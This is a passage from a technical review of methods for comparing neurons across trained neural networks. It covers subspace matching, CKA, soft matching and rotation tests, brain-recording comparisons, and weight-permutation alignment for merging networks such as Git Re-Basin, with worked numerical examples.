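|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.995 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.87 |
| 0.87 | 25% | 0.50 |

The last row corresponds to the 0.5 threshold in the one-to-one comparison of AlexNet, where many neurons already failed. A tolerance of 0.3 is much stricter.

The definition does not subtract a neuron's mean, so two neurons with high average outputs can match even if they correlate only modestly. For example, A2 and B2 correlate at only 0.71, but each differs from a multiple of the other by about 25% of its own length, so they match at ε = 0.3.

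Combining two matches always gives another match. Suppose a neuron in X₁ is close to a weighted sum of the neurons in Y₁. Adding the neurons of Y₂ cannot make the fit worse, because they can always have a weight of zero. The union of all matches is thus itself a match, called the *maximum match* (X\*, Y\*), and it contains every neuron that belongs to any match. For layers of p₁ and p₂ neurons, Wang and colleagues define the *maximum matching similarity* as the fraction of neurons it contains:

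$$s(\varepsilon) = \frac{|X^*| + |Y^*|}{p_1 + p_2}$$

Two networks can have a similarity of 1 even if their neurons do not match individually, because the maximum match could be one large group that agrees only as a whole. Wang and colleagues therefore define a *simple match* as a match that is not a union of smaller ones, and prove that every match is a union of simple matches. With ε = 0, networks A and B have a similarity of 1 and two simple matches, ({A1}, {B3}) and ({A2, A3}, {B1, B2}). Many simple matches with one neuron on each side would mean that individual neurons correspond, whereas if all the simple matches are large, only large groups of neurons correspond.

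### Finding the maximum match by elimination

The algorithm for finding the maximum match starts with every neuron in both layers. It removes each neuron in the first network that is too far from the span of the second network's neurons, then each neuron in the second that is too far from the span of those left in the first. It repeats these two steps until there are no more neurons to remove.

Suppose networks C and D produce these outputs for four pictures, and ε is 0.3:

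| Picture | C1 | C2 | C3 | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

1. We check network C against all of D. C1 and C2 are exact weighted sums of D's neurons, since C2 is D2 plus D3. But no neuron in D responds to the truck, so the best fit to C3 leaves a remainder of length 1. C3 has length 1.41, so the relative error is 0.71 and we remove C3.
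2. We check network D against C1 and C2. D1 passes, with a relative error of 0.14. D2 and D3 each have a relative error of 0.71, because C2 responds equally to the dog and the car and cannot separate them. We remove both.
3. We check C1 and C2 against D1, the only neuron left in D. C1 passes with an error of 0.20. C2 now has an error of 0.99, so we remove it.
4. We check D1 against C1. The error is 0.20, so D1 passes and the procedure ends.

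The maximum match is ({C1}, {D1}), and the similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. The algorithm removed C2 even though network D reproduces it perfectly, because D does so only by combining two neurons that network C cannot reproduce individually.

The two layers therefore have more in common than the score suggests. Their spans share two of three dimensions, but C2's dimension does not count toward the score because network D spreads it over two neurons that also carry something else. A conference reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper raised the general problem that a search for matching subsets of neurons might miss a shared direction that combines all the neurons in each layer.

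The example also conflicts with a statement by Klabunde and colleagues that maximum matching similarity does not change under any reversible linear recombination of neurons. If we replace D2 with D2 + D3 and leave D3 as it is, the layer's span stays the same, but C2 now has an exact match and the similarity rises from 0.33 to 0.67. So this measure, unlike the canonical correlations, depends on the choice of axes.

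The algorithm finds a simple match containing a particular neuron by starting from the maximum match, deleting one neuron at a time and repeating the elimination after each deletion. It keeps the smaller result if it still contains the chosen neuron. With approximate matching, one neuron can belong to many simple matches, so Wang and colleagues ran a randomised version several times and estimated the distribution of match sizes from the results.

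### Matches in VGG and ResNet networks

Wang and colleagues applied the method to two families of image classifiers: VGG, a plain stack of convolutional layers, and ResNet, which adds residual connections. For each architecture and dataset, they trained five networks from different starting weights and averaged the similarity over all pairs of networks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 91.1% for VGG11 to 95.3% for ResNet34. They also tested VGG16 on ImageNet.

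The maximum matching similarity was very low in most convolutional layers, and almost zero in deep networks. It was higher near the input and, in some networks, near the output. It varied little from one pair of networks to another.

Wang and colleagues did not take either exception as a sign that the networks had learned the same features. Near the input, each neuron has few weights and both networks see the same images. A 3-by-3 filter over three colour channels, for example, has 27 weights, so before the nonlinearity every such neuron in both networks is a weighted sum of the same 27 input values, plus a constant. Near the output, two accurate networks must agree because they give mostly the same answers. The ImageNet networks were less accurate and did not agree there.

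How similar the early layers look depends on the tolerance, ε. A reviewer of the draft by Wang and colleagues observed that the lower layers reached high similarity only at ε = 0.5, which allows up to a quarter of a neuron's squared length to go unexplained, and asked how to interpret a given combination of tolerance and similarity. The reviewer also asked how much similarity would arise without any shared learning. In the published supplement, two untrained networks already match to some extent, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their weights coming from the same random distribution. A trained and an untrained network were much less alike. A modest similarity score is therefore weak evidence of shared learned features.

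The sizes of the simple matches are evidence against individual correspondence, even in layers that were similar overall. Wang and colleagues found that in a layer close to the output, with ε = 0.152, the maximum match contained 118 neurons of one network and the simple matches had sizes of roughly 85 to 110, so these neurons matched only in groups nearly as large as the maximum match. In a layer close to the input, with ε = 0.3, the maximum match contained 44 neurons of one network, and again few of the simple matches were small. They concluded that almost no single neuron or small set of neurons learned a similar representation in both networks.

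This seems to contradict the small shared groups in AlexNet's first layers, but the two studies required very different levels of accuracy. The sparse predictions for conv1 left nearly half of the variance unexplained, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.7. For conv2, ε would be almost 0.9. Groups that fit this loosely would not count as matches at an ε near 0.3.

### Can networks with equal outputs fail to match?

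Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, objected that two networks can have identical outputs and no match in a hidden layer. The paper's numerical example contains a mistake. For the input (1, 1), its two networks output (0, 0) and (1, 1), so they do not compute the same function.

The general point is still correct. For example, two networks could each take three non-negative inputs, u, v and w. One has hidden neurons that output u + v and w, and the other has hidden neurons that output u and v + w. In both networks, the hidden neurons sum to u + v + w. If each input is active alone in one example, at the same strength, every neuron has a relative error of at least 0.5, so the hidden layers have no match at ε = 0.3.

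Two networks can therefore perform equally well despite low similarity, but this does not show that the measure is wrong. The hidden layers in this example do differ, because only the second network keeps u separate from v. Johnson also argued that two hidden layers are structurally equivalent if their subspaces are *isomorphic*, meaning that a reversible linear map connects them. This standard is too weak, since any two subspaces of the same dimension are isomorphic, even if they distinguish different inputs.

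### Why CKA can be high when few neurons match

A year after the subspace results, Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to identify corresponding layers almost perfectly in similar convolutional networks. Csiszárik and colleagues later reported average CKA scores of 0.92 for ResNet-20 and 0.88 for a ten-layer convolutional network, both trained on CIFAR-10. They measured these after a trained linear layer had transformed one network's activations for use in the other, so scores for the raw activations could differ. Even so, scores this high are hard to reconcile with the idea that the networks have almost nothing in common.

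The main reason is how the two measures treat directions along which activations vary little. Kornblith and colleagues found that the directions two networks share are mostly those with the largest variance. The shared subspace had far fewer dimensions than the layer had neurons. In the next-to-last layer, which had 64 neurons, it had about 10 dimensions, one for each class in CIFAR-10.

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that CKA weights each component by the square of its variance, so a shared direction with ten times the variance of another counts a hundred times as much.

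For an invented example, suppose two layers of 64 neurons share 10 uncorrelated directions, each with a variance of 10. Each layer also has 54 directions of its own, with a variance of 1, that are unrelated to anything in the other layer. Linear CKA is then

$$\frac{10 \times 10^2}{10 \times 10^2 + 54 \times 1^2} \approx 0.95$$

The shared directions account for 100 of the 154 units of variance in each layer, or 65%. If every neuron mixes all the directions in the same proportions, the other network can explain 65% of each neuron's variance, which leaves a relative error of √0.35, or about 0.59. No neuron belongs to a match at ε = 0.3 or 0.5, so the maximum matching similarity is 0 while CKA is 0.95. To bring every neuron within a tolerance of 0.3, the shared directions would need about 55 times the variance of the others, not 10 times.

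Subspace matching also counts a neuron either fully or not at all. At ε = 0.3, a neuron that the other network explains to 90% counts no more than one it cannot explain at all, and removing it can cause other neurons to fail to match, as happened to C2. Linear regression gives partial credit and would score the two layers in the invented example at 0.65.

The BERT experiment by Ding and colleagues showed that CKA depends little on low-variance directions. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) reports a similar test on ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the same architecture and dataset that Wang and colleagues had tested. Averaged over the first and last layers, about 99% of the principal components had to be deleted before CKA changed more than it does with a new random seed. In *Geometric Stability* (2026), the CKA score between the original representation and a version reduced to its top 300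 components was 0.972 for vision and 0.993 for language.

How much the networks share thus depends partly on whether the low-variance directions matter. If they are mostly noise, requiring a match for every neuron's full activity exaggerates the differences between networks. If the networks use them, CKA hides real differences. Csiszárik and colleagues joined networks through maps limited to 4, 8 or 16 directions. Maps trained to preserve accuracy did better than maps chosen to preserve as much variance as possible, so the directions with the most variance are not always the most useful.

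Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks had learned different representations or whether subspace matching was a poor way to compare them. The later results suggest that the networks share a small, high-variance subspace and differ in much of the rest. This fits both the high CKA scores and the near absence of strict matches, but it does not show how that subspace is oriented relative to individual neurons. In the invented example, rotating either layer would leave CKA at 0.95, whether or not any neuron in one network resembled a neuron in the other.

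## Soft matching and tests of whether the neuron axes are shared

The neuron axes of two networks agree to some degree if randomly rotating one layer makes the networks' neurons match less well. Researchers had to extend one-to-one matching before they could run this test on layers of different sizes.

### From a pairing to a distance

Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, require a distance between layers to be zero exactly when the layers are equivalent, to be the same in both directions, and to satisfy the *triangle inequality*. This means the distance between two layers can never exceed the sum of their distances to a third. Without the triangle inequality, two layers could both be close to a third and still be far from each other, which makes it hard to sort networks into clusters.

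Subtracting a correlation from 1 does not give a proper distance, because the result can violate the triangle inequality. In the invented example with four pictures, neuron A2 correlates at 0.71 with both B1 and B2, so its distance from each is 0.29. B1 and B2 are uncorrelated, so the distance between them is 1, which is more than 0.29 + 0.29. Subtracting the plain mean of the canonical correlations from 1 has the same problem. Williams and colleagues fix it by taking the arccosine, which turns correlations into angles. A2 is then 45 degrees from both B1 and B2, which are 90 degrees apart, so the inequality holds.

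For paired neurons, they define a distance that allows only reordering. Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two layers with equally many neurons. The *one-to-one matching distance* is what remains after the best reordering of Y, and the *Procrustes distance* is what remains after the best rotation, with mirror images allowed:

$$d_{\text{one}} = \min_{P} \lVert X - YP \rVert_F, \qquad d_{\text{Proc}} = \min_{Q} \lVert X - YQ \rVert_F$$

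P ranges over permutation matrices and Q over rotations. Every permutation matrix is also a rotation in this sense, so the Procrustes distance is never larger than the distance computed with permutations.

The pair of neurons A2 and A3 in network A differs from the pair B1 and B2 in network B only by a rotation and a uniform enlargement. After centering the neurons and scaling each matrix to a total length of 1, the Procrustes distance between the pairs is therefore 0, while the one-to-one matching distance is 0.77. Two layers with no correlation between their neurons would be 1.41 apart on either measure.

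Both distances satisfy the triangle inequality, because two reorderings in a row make another reordering, the same is true of rotations, and neither changes any lengths. If one reordering brings layer Y close to X and another brings Z close to Y, applying both leaves Z no farther from X than the sum of the two remaining distances. Williams and colleagues also found that stricter distances need fewer inputs to reach a stable value, since a flexible alignment can fit chance patterns in a small sample.

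### Soft matching for layers of different sizes

A one-to-one matching between layers of unequal size leaves some neurons out. Williams and colleagues suggest reducing both layers to the same number of principal components, which discards the neuron axes, or adding silent neurons to the smaller layer. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) instead allows each neuron's weight to be split among several neurons in the other layer.

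If the layers have N₁ and N₂ neurons, each neuron in the first starts with a weight of 1/N₁, and each neuron in the second must receive a total of 1/N₂. Moving weight from neuron i to neuron j costs the squared distance between their activation vectors. The *soft matching distance* is the square root of the lowest possible total cost:

$$d_{\text{soft}} = \sqrt{\min_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\lVert x_i - y_j \rVert^2}$$

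P_ij is the weight moved from i to j. Finding P is an optimal transport problem, like finding the cheapest way to ship goods from warehouses to shops.

Suppose the first layer has neurons 1 and 2, and the second has neurons X, Y and Z. Neuron 1 correlates with them at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and neuron 2 at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If we center all neurons and scale them to length 1, the cheapest plan is also the one with the highest total correlation:

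| | X | Y | Z | Weight sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Weight received | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Neuron 1 fills X, neuron 2 fills Z, and the remaining weight from each goes to Y. The *soft matching score* is the sum of each weight times its correlation, which is 0.75 here. Unlike a semi-matching score, it doesn't depend on which layer comes first.

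When the two sets of neurons are the same size, splitting brings no benefit. Two neurons can be paired one-to-one with two others in only two ways, and any split plan is a weighted average of these pairings. Its total mismatch is the same weighted average of their mismatches, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. The same holds for N neurons because, by the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, every allowed table of weights is a weighted average of permutations. Soft matching therefore returns a one-to-one matching, apart from ties, and its distance is the one-to-one distance divided by √N.

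Semi-matching can also give two unrelated layers perfect scores with the same wide layer, as Khosla and Williams show with a case of the following form. Suppose one layer has three colour detectors, another has three shape detectors that do not correlate with them, and a third has all six. Semi-matching gives each small layer a perfect score with the wide one. Soft matching gives each a score of 0.5, because half of the wide layer's neurons have no counterpart in the small layer.

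However, soft matching is sensitive to duplicate neurons. Suppose one layer has a fur neuron and a wheel neuron, and another has two identical fur neurons and one wheel neuron. A sixth of the total weight must then move from the first layer's wheel neuron to the second layer's fur neurons. If the two features are uncorrelated, the score is 0.83, even though every neuron has a perfect counterpart in the other layer.

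Published scores are not always comparable either. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) uses the same weights but correlates each neuron with a blend of its partners. In the colour and shape example, this gives 0.71 when the wide layer predicts the colour layer and 0.5 in the other direction.

### The rotation test

Khosla and Williams contrast two hypotheses. The *arbitrary basis hypothesis* is that trained networks share a subspace, but their neuron axes point in unrelated directions within it. The *convergent basis hypothesis* is that networks trained from different starting weights develop similar neurons.

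To decide between them, they drew a random rotation matrix Q and applied partial rotations Q^α to one network's layer, with α running from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). They calculated the soft matching score at each step. CKA and the Procrustes distance don't change under these rotations. If the axes were unrelated to begin with, rotating them should not change the soft matching score on average, so a steady fall in the score is evidence for a convergent basis.

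In the version of AlexNet that Khosla and Williams used, most of the 64 first-layer filters are recognisable edge detectors. After they applied a random rotation to the set of filters, hardly any trace of edge detection remained in the individual filters, although CCA, CKA and Procrustes treat the original and rotated sets as equivalent.

They then made three comparisons between deeper networks: two ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random initial weights, ResNet20 against VGG16, and a network trained on CIFAR-10 against one trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. In all three comparisons, the score was highest on the original neuron axes and fell gradually as the rotation increased, in both early and late convolutional layers. The axes of these networks therefore match better than random axes would, even across architectures and datasets.

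The rotation test can come out positive even when about 90% of neurons have no partner. Suppose that two layers each have 512 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, and that the layers span the same subspace. If 51 neurons have exact partners and the other 461 are random mixtures of the remaining 461 in the other layer, the soft matching score is about 0.22. Rotating one whole layer at random lowers the score to about 0.13, the level that the best matching reaches by chance, so the test is positive.

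The score can also fall after a random rotation even when no neuron has an individual counterpart. Suppose every neuron in both networks responds more strongly to high-contrast pictures, this shared response makes up half of each neuron's variance, and the rest is unrelated noise. Every neuron in one network then correlates at 0.5 with every neuron in the other. A random rotation reverses the sign of the shared response in about half of the neurons, so the score drops from 0.5 to nearly zero. The original axes agree only in that they all point the same way along one common direction. Comparing the best matching with randomly chosen pairs would reveal this, because the random pairs would also score 0.5.

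*Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) makes a much larger comparison, covering dozens of vision models. It aligned the models' layers by linear regression, by rotation and by matching neurons. Rotation did almost as well as regression. Matching neurons scored lower but significantly above chance. On all three measures, agreement between copies of the same architecture was highest in the early layers and declined with depth. The gap between rotation and matching is the agreement that exists between populations of neurons but not between individual neurons.

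In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the search for shared axes to recordings from several brain systems. They found consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. They also found that these axes have advantages, including fewer active neurons, less wiring to later stages and better generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. These advantages could explain why separate systems arrive at similar axes. The importance of faces or food to people is a less general explanation because, as *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out, networks to which these things do not matter also develop neurons selective for single classes.

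### Comparing networks with brain recordings

Khosla and Williams also used soft matching to compare image classifiers with the human brain. The brain data came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains functional MRI (fMRI) scans of people looking at photographs. The comparison used 1,000 images that four participants had each seen three times. The models were two convolutional networks (AlexNet and ResNet50), a vision transformer, and a hybrid of ResNet50 and a transformer, all trained to classify objects.

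Visual information in the brain runs along three main pathways. Neuroscientists associate the ventral stream with recognising objects, the dorsal stream with guiding actions, and the lateral stream with perceiving actions and social situations. A model trained on objects should therefore resemble the ventral stream most. Linear regression from the models to the brain did not show this clearly, because it ranked the combinations of models and streams much the same. With soft matching, all the models fitted the ventral stream better than the other two, and the convolutional networks fitted it better than the transformers. Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks*, later found clear differences between the streams by breaking each stream's responses into a few dominant components.

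The result for the streams agrees with what neuroscientists already believed, which is a reason to trust the measure but not a strong test of it. The advantage of convolutional networks may be due to where the models were measured. Khosla and Williams compared the next-to-last representation of each model, which in a standard vision transformer comes from the residual stream, where no nonlinearity singles out particular axes. Soft matching may have given the transformers lower scores for this reason. The brain comparison also used voxels, small blocks of tissue whose signals each combine a great many neurons, rather than individual neurons.

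### Leaving some neurons unmatched

Soft matching has to place all the weight, so noisy voxels and neurons without a counterpart still receive partners. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) relaxes this rule by letting neurons send or receive less than their full weight and requiring only a fraction s of the total to move. In the table above, setting s to 2/3 would keep 1 matched with X and 2 with Z, and leave Y without a partner.

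To choose s, Kapoor and colleagues plot the cost of the matching against the fraction left out and look for the sharpest bend, where including more neurons starts to raise the cost steeply. In a simulation, layers of 120 and 190 neurons shared 100 neurons, and the rest were noise. The shared neurons held 53% of the weight in the larger layer. The method chose 47%, so it excluded the noise but also a few genuine matches. They note that the rule can fail when the curve has no clear bend. The partial version also no longer satisfies the triangle inequality.

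In another simulation, partial and ordinary soft matching ranked two candidate layers in opposite order. The first candidate contained all 100 neurons of a reference layer plus 60 noise neurons. The second contained 100 neurons, 80 of which matched the reference. Partial soft matching scored the first higher (0.715 to 0.645), while ordinary soft matching scored the second higher (0.415 to 0.339). The partial method's ranking is correct only if the extra neurons are irrelevant. In a trained network, they could be features that the other network lacks, and a researcher interested in overall similarity would want them to affect the score.

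Kapoor and colleagues pooled voxels from two visual areas at a time and checked how often a voxel in one person was matched with a voxel from the corresponding area in another. Partial matching was more precise than ordinary soft matching for all 15 pairs of areas, though often only slightly. The largest gain was from 83.3% to 97.1%, with partial matching using only 42% of the voxels. A simpler approach drops voxels that respond inconsistently to repeats of the same picture. At the stricter of two cutoffs, it did better than partial matching on eight of the 15 pairs, but unlike partial matching, it needs repeated measurements.

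The results for artificial networks are more direct evidence about whether neurons correspond. Kapoor and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet from different starting weights, and generated the image that most excites each neuron. The images were nearly identical for pairs in the best-matched 10%, but showed different patterns for pairs in the worst-matched 10%. A general response to contrast would not produce such specific resemblances, so at least some of the best-matched neurons appear to be genuine counterparts.

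They also repeated the rotation test while varying s. The score fell after rotation in every convolutional layer and at every value of s, including values that kept only the closest matches. The method selects the best matches again after each rotation, so any good pairs in the rotated layer would also have been counted. This result supports shared axes among the best-matched neurons, but it doesn't show how many neurons are in that group.

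### Does similarity between populations imply similarity between neurons?

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* that a high CKA score gives little information about how a network's individual neurons respond. This is true mathematically, since neurons A2 and A3 have a CKA of 1 with B1 and B2 although no pair correlates above 0.71. They test experimentally whether trained networks can also differ in this way.

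They trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits. Half of the networks had an extra training objective that pulled neurons with the same preferred digit toward the same pattern of responses. The table gives average similarity to ordinarily trained networks, with 20 random seeds per group. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), like CKA, compares which inputs each layer treats as similar.

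| Measure | Ordinary training | With the additional objective |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes (share of variance explained) | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The first three measures did not differ significantly between the groups, and accuracy was about 98.5% in both. Gromov–Wasserstein similarity fell by almost half. It measures how differently each pair of neurons within a network responds, then searches for the assignment of neurons between networks that best preserves these differences.

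The study does not directly test neuron correspondence, because none of its measures pairs neurons by their responses to the same inputs. The low Gromov–Wasserstein score is still evidence that not every neuron has a close counterpart. If every neuron had one, the differences between neurons would be nearly the same in both networks, and the score would be near 1. But a score can also be high when the neurons don't match. If we swapped all the 3s and 8s in the data for one network, its neurons would respond to the wrong digits, but the differences between them would stay the same. The 0.958 between ordinary networks is therefore no evidence that their neurons match.

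The experiment shows that two networks can have nearly identical CKA scores and differently tuned neurons. Producing this difference required a special training objective, which Bertram and colleagues acknowledge changed the connections between neurons and the sharpness of their responses at the same time. CKA was also somewhat sensitive to the objective, falling to 0.936 when they made it five times stronger. The differences in behaviour were small. On heavily blurred digits, average accuracy was 31.8% with ordinary training and 28.2% with the additional objective, and the gap was not significant at any single level of blur.

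Their recordings from mice suggest that a high population score between two networks could also mislead by depending on a small share of the neurons. Among 1,139 neurons in the retina and 630 in the visual cortex, well-chosen samples of 5% had close to the maximum similarity to the full population. For RSA and CKA, even random samples came close.

*Contravariance Theory*, by contrast, proves that under certain conditions, similar populations must have similar neurons. Suppose network A applies ReLUs to the totals z₁ and z₂, and network B applies them to the same totals rotated by 45 degrees. Each ReLU puts a bend in what the next layer receives. In network A the bends lie where z₁ or z₂ is zero, and in network B they lie where the sum or difference of z₁ and z₂ is zero. A linear map can stretch or mix the outputs but cannot move a bend, so the next layers can match linearly only if the bends,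 and therefore the neuron axes, coincide.

The theorem assumes that the two networks' totals match linearly, both before the ReLU and at the next layer. It covers only neurons that the task uses, meaning that the neuron's total is above zero for some inputs and below zero for others, and the next layer gives the neuron some weight. If a layer has 512 neurons and no network of that design could solve the task with fewer than 128 in use, at least 128 must have exact counterparts in the other network. A second version allows small errors in the linear match, but its guarantee depends on constants that nobody has yet calculated for real networks.

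The argument applies to the MLP neurons of a transformer but not to its residual stream. *Contravariance Theory* uses this difference to explain why Kapoor and colleagues' 2025 comparison of vision transformers, which used the residual stream, did not find privileged axes. On this account, the same test should find them in the MLP neurons.

Researchers disagree about what makes networks alike. *Contravariance Theory* attributes the similarity to hard tasks, which leave few good solutions. In a 2025 comparison, Kapoor and colleagues found that nearly all the eventual agreement between networks appeared within the first pass through the training data, well before accuracy levelled off. They attribute this agreement mainly to the shared images and architecture. But they tracked it with Procrustes alignment, which ignores the neuron axes, so individual neurons may have come to match earlier or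 later than the populations did.

The digit experiment does not contradict the theorem. Recognising digits is easy, so a layer may need only a few of its neurons, in which case the theorem guarantees few matches. A CKA of 0.976 is also not an exact linear match, and the remaining difference may lie in low-variance directions that the neurons use. For harder tasks, the number of guaranteed matches depends on how many neurons a layer needs, which researchers could estimate by removing neurons or retraining the network with narrower layers.

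## Testing an alignment by merging or joining networks

A matching procedure pairs neurons whether or not they do the same job. One way to check the pairs is to merge the networks. If every neuron in network A has a true counterpart in network B, reordering B's neurons to match A's and averaging the two sets of weights should produce a network that performs about as well as the originals. Another way is to join the two networks with a stitching layer, as Godfrey and colleagues did.

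### Linear interpolation and the loss barrier

Let θ_A and θ_B be the lists of all weights and constants in two networks of the same design. *Linear interpolation* mixes them in a proportion λ between 0 and 1:

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_A + \lambda\,\theta_B$$

At λ = 0.5, the midpoint, this is the plain average. Let L be the *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces. The *loss barrier* is the largest amount by which the loss of a mixed network exceeds the same mixture of the two original losses:

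$$B = \max_{\lambda}\,\big[\,L(\theta_\lambda) - (1-\lambda)\,L(\theta_A) - \lambda\,L(\theta_B)\,\big]$$

This version comes from *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, 2021). A barrier near zero means every network on the line between A and B works about as well as A and B. *BUMP* (2026) also defines an accuracy barrier, which compares the lowest accuracy on the line with the average accuracy of A and B.

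The earlier example network, with hidden neurons ReLU(u − v) and ReLU(2v) and output weights 3 and 1, shows why averaging fails without alignment. If we average it with a copy whose two neurons are swapped along with their output weights, both hidden neurons become ReLU(0.5u + 0.5v), and both output weights become 2.

| Input (u, v) | Output of either original | Output of the average |
|---|---|---|
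| (5, 0) | 15 | 10 |
| (0, 5) | 10 | 10 |
| (5, 5) | 10 | 20 |

The averaged network's output depends only on the sum of u and v, so it is the same for the first and second inputs. The two original networks compute the same function, but if their outputs are the correct answers and the loss is the mean squared error on these three inputs, the barrier between them is 125/3, or about 41.7. Undoing the swap before averaging gives back the original network, so the barrier disappears.

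### Aligning neurons before training a curve

Researchers knew before 2020 that a curved path of low loss often connects two trained networks, even when the straight line between them passes through a region of high loss. In *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested whether aligning the neurons first makes such a path easier to find. They matched the neurons in each layer one to one by correlation, as Li and colleagues had, and reordered the second network's neurons accordingly. They then trained a curve between the two networks, keeping its ends fixed and adjusting the middle to lower the average loss along it.

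Networks along the curve were more accurate on test images with alignment than without it. Matching neurons by the correlation between their outputs worked better than minimising the distance between their pre-activations. The matching was the same with 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 training images from CIFAR-100. Tatro and colleagues then adjusted the reordering and the curve in turn, and found little room to improve on the reordering from correlation.

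They also proved that alignment tightens an upper bound on the loss along the curve, although a tighter bound does not guarantee a lower loss.

A better curve after reordering neurons is weak evidence that the paired neurons correspond. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that reordering can help even in networks without a nonlinearity, whose neuron axes have no special status. The perfect solutions of such a network can form regions that no continuous path connects. Two solutions may lie in different regions because the mixing that turns one hidden layer into the other includes a mirror reflection. Swapping any two neurons supplies the missing reflection, regardless of what those neurons do.

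### The conjecture that reordering removes the barrier

A straight line is a stricter test because its two ends fix every point between them. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, for wide enough networks, most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches of data) can have their neurons reordered so that no barrier remains on the line between any two solutions.

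Without reordering, the barriers varied greatly. The table gives them in training error, on a scale from 0 to 1. The multilayer perceptron has one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, and the small convolutional network has two convolutional layers. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographed house numbers.

| Architecture | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
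| Multilayer perceptron | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Small convolutional network | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| VGG16 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| ResNet18 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Averaging left the deep networks performing about as badly as random guessing, which is wrong 90% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99% of the time on CIFAR-100. In the shallow networks, the barrier rose with width until the network was just large enough to fit the training data, then fell as width increased further. Adding layers raised the barrier sharply.

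Trying every reordering is feasible only up to about 16 neurons in a single hidden layer. Entezari and colleagues therefore used simulated annealing, which tries random reorderings and keeps those that help. This lowered the barrier considerably for pairs of shallow networks on MNIST and SVHN, but only slightly for deeper networks.

Their main evidence was indirect. They compared the barriers between independently trained networks with the barriers between randomly shuffled copies of one network, for which the conjecture is true by construction. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the two kinds of barrier were similar before and after the search. For VGG and ResNet, however, the search also failed on the shuffled copies, where a perfect reordering existed, so its failure on independently trained networks is not evidence against the conjecture. The similarity of the barriers is also little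 evidence for the conjecture, because all of these merged networks performed close to chance.

### Weight matching in Git Re-Basin

A year later, *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) removed the barrier between some deep networks with a faster search. Its *weight matching* method uses no data. It looks for the reordering of B's neurons that makes B's weights as similar as possible to A's, assuming that neurons with similar incoming and outgoing weights compute similar things.

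Let W_ℓ be the weights into layer ℓ, and let P_ℓ be the permutation matrix that reorders that layer of B. The goal is to maximise the sum of dot products between A's weights and B's reordered weights:

$$\sum_{\ell} \big\langle W_\ell^{A},\; P_\ell\, W_\ell^{B}\, P_{\ell-1}^\top \big\rangle$$

With two or more hidden layers, the reorderings depend on each other, because changing the order of one layer also changes the order of the next layer's incoming weights. The joint problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. But if we hold the neighbouring layers fixed, finding the best order for one layer is an ordinary assignment problem with the score table

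$$C_\ell = W_\ell^{A} P_{\ell-1} (W_\ell^{B})^\top + (W_{\ell+1}^{A})^\top P_{\ell+1} W_{\ell+1}^{B}$$

The entry for neuron i in A and neuron j in B is the dot product of their incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights, given the current order of the neighbouring layers. The algorithm starts with B's neurons in their original order, solves the assignment for each layer in random sequence, and repeats until nothing changes.

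In the tiny network and its swapped copy, the incoming weights of A's neurons are (1, −1) and (0, 2), with outgoing weights 3 and 1. B has the same neurons in the opposite order. The scores are:

| | B's first neuron | B's second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A's first neuron | −2 + 3 = 1 | 2 + 9 = 11 |
| A's second neuron | 4 + 1 = 5 | −2 + 3 = 1 |

Swapping gives a total of 16 and keeping the order gives 2, so one step of the algorithm undoes the shuffle.

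Ainsworth and colleagues compared weight matching, activation matching, and a much slower method that trains the reordering to lower the loss at the midpoint between the two networks. All three removed the barrier on MNIST. The slow method performed best overall by a small margin, but weight matching ran in seconds.

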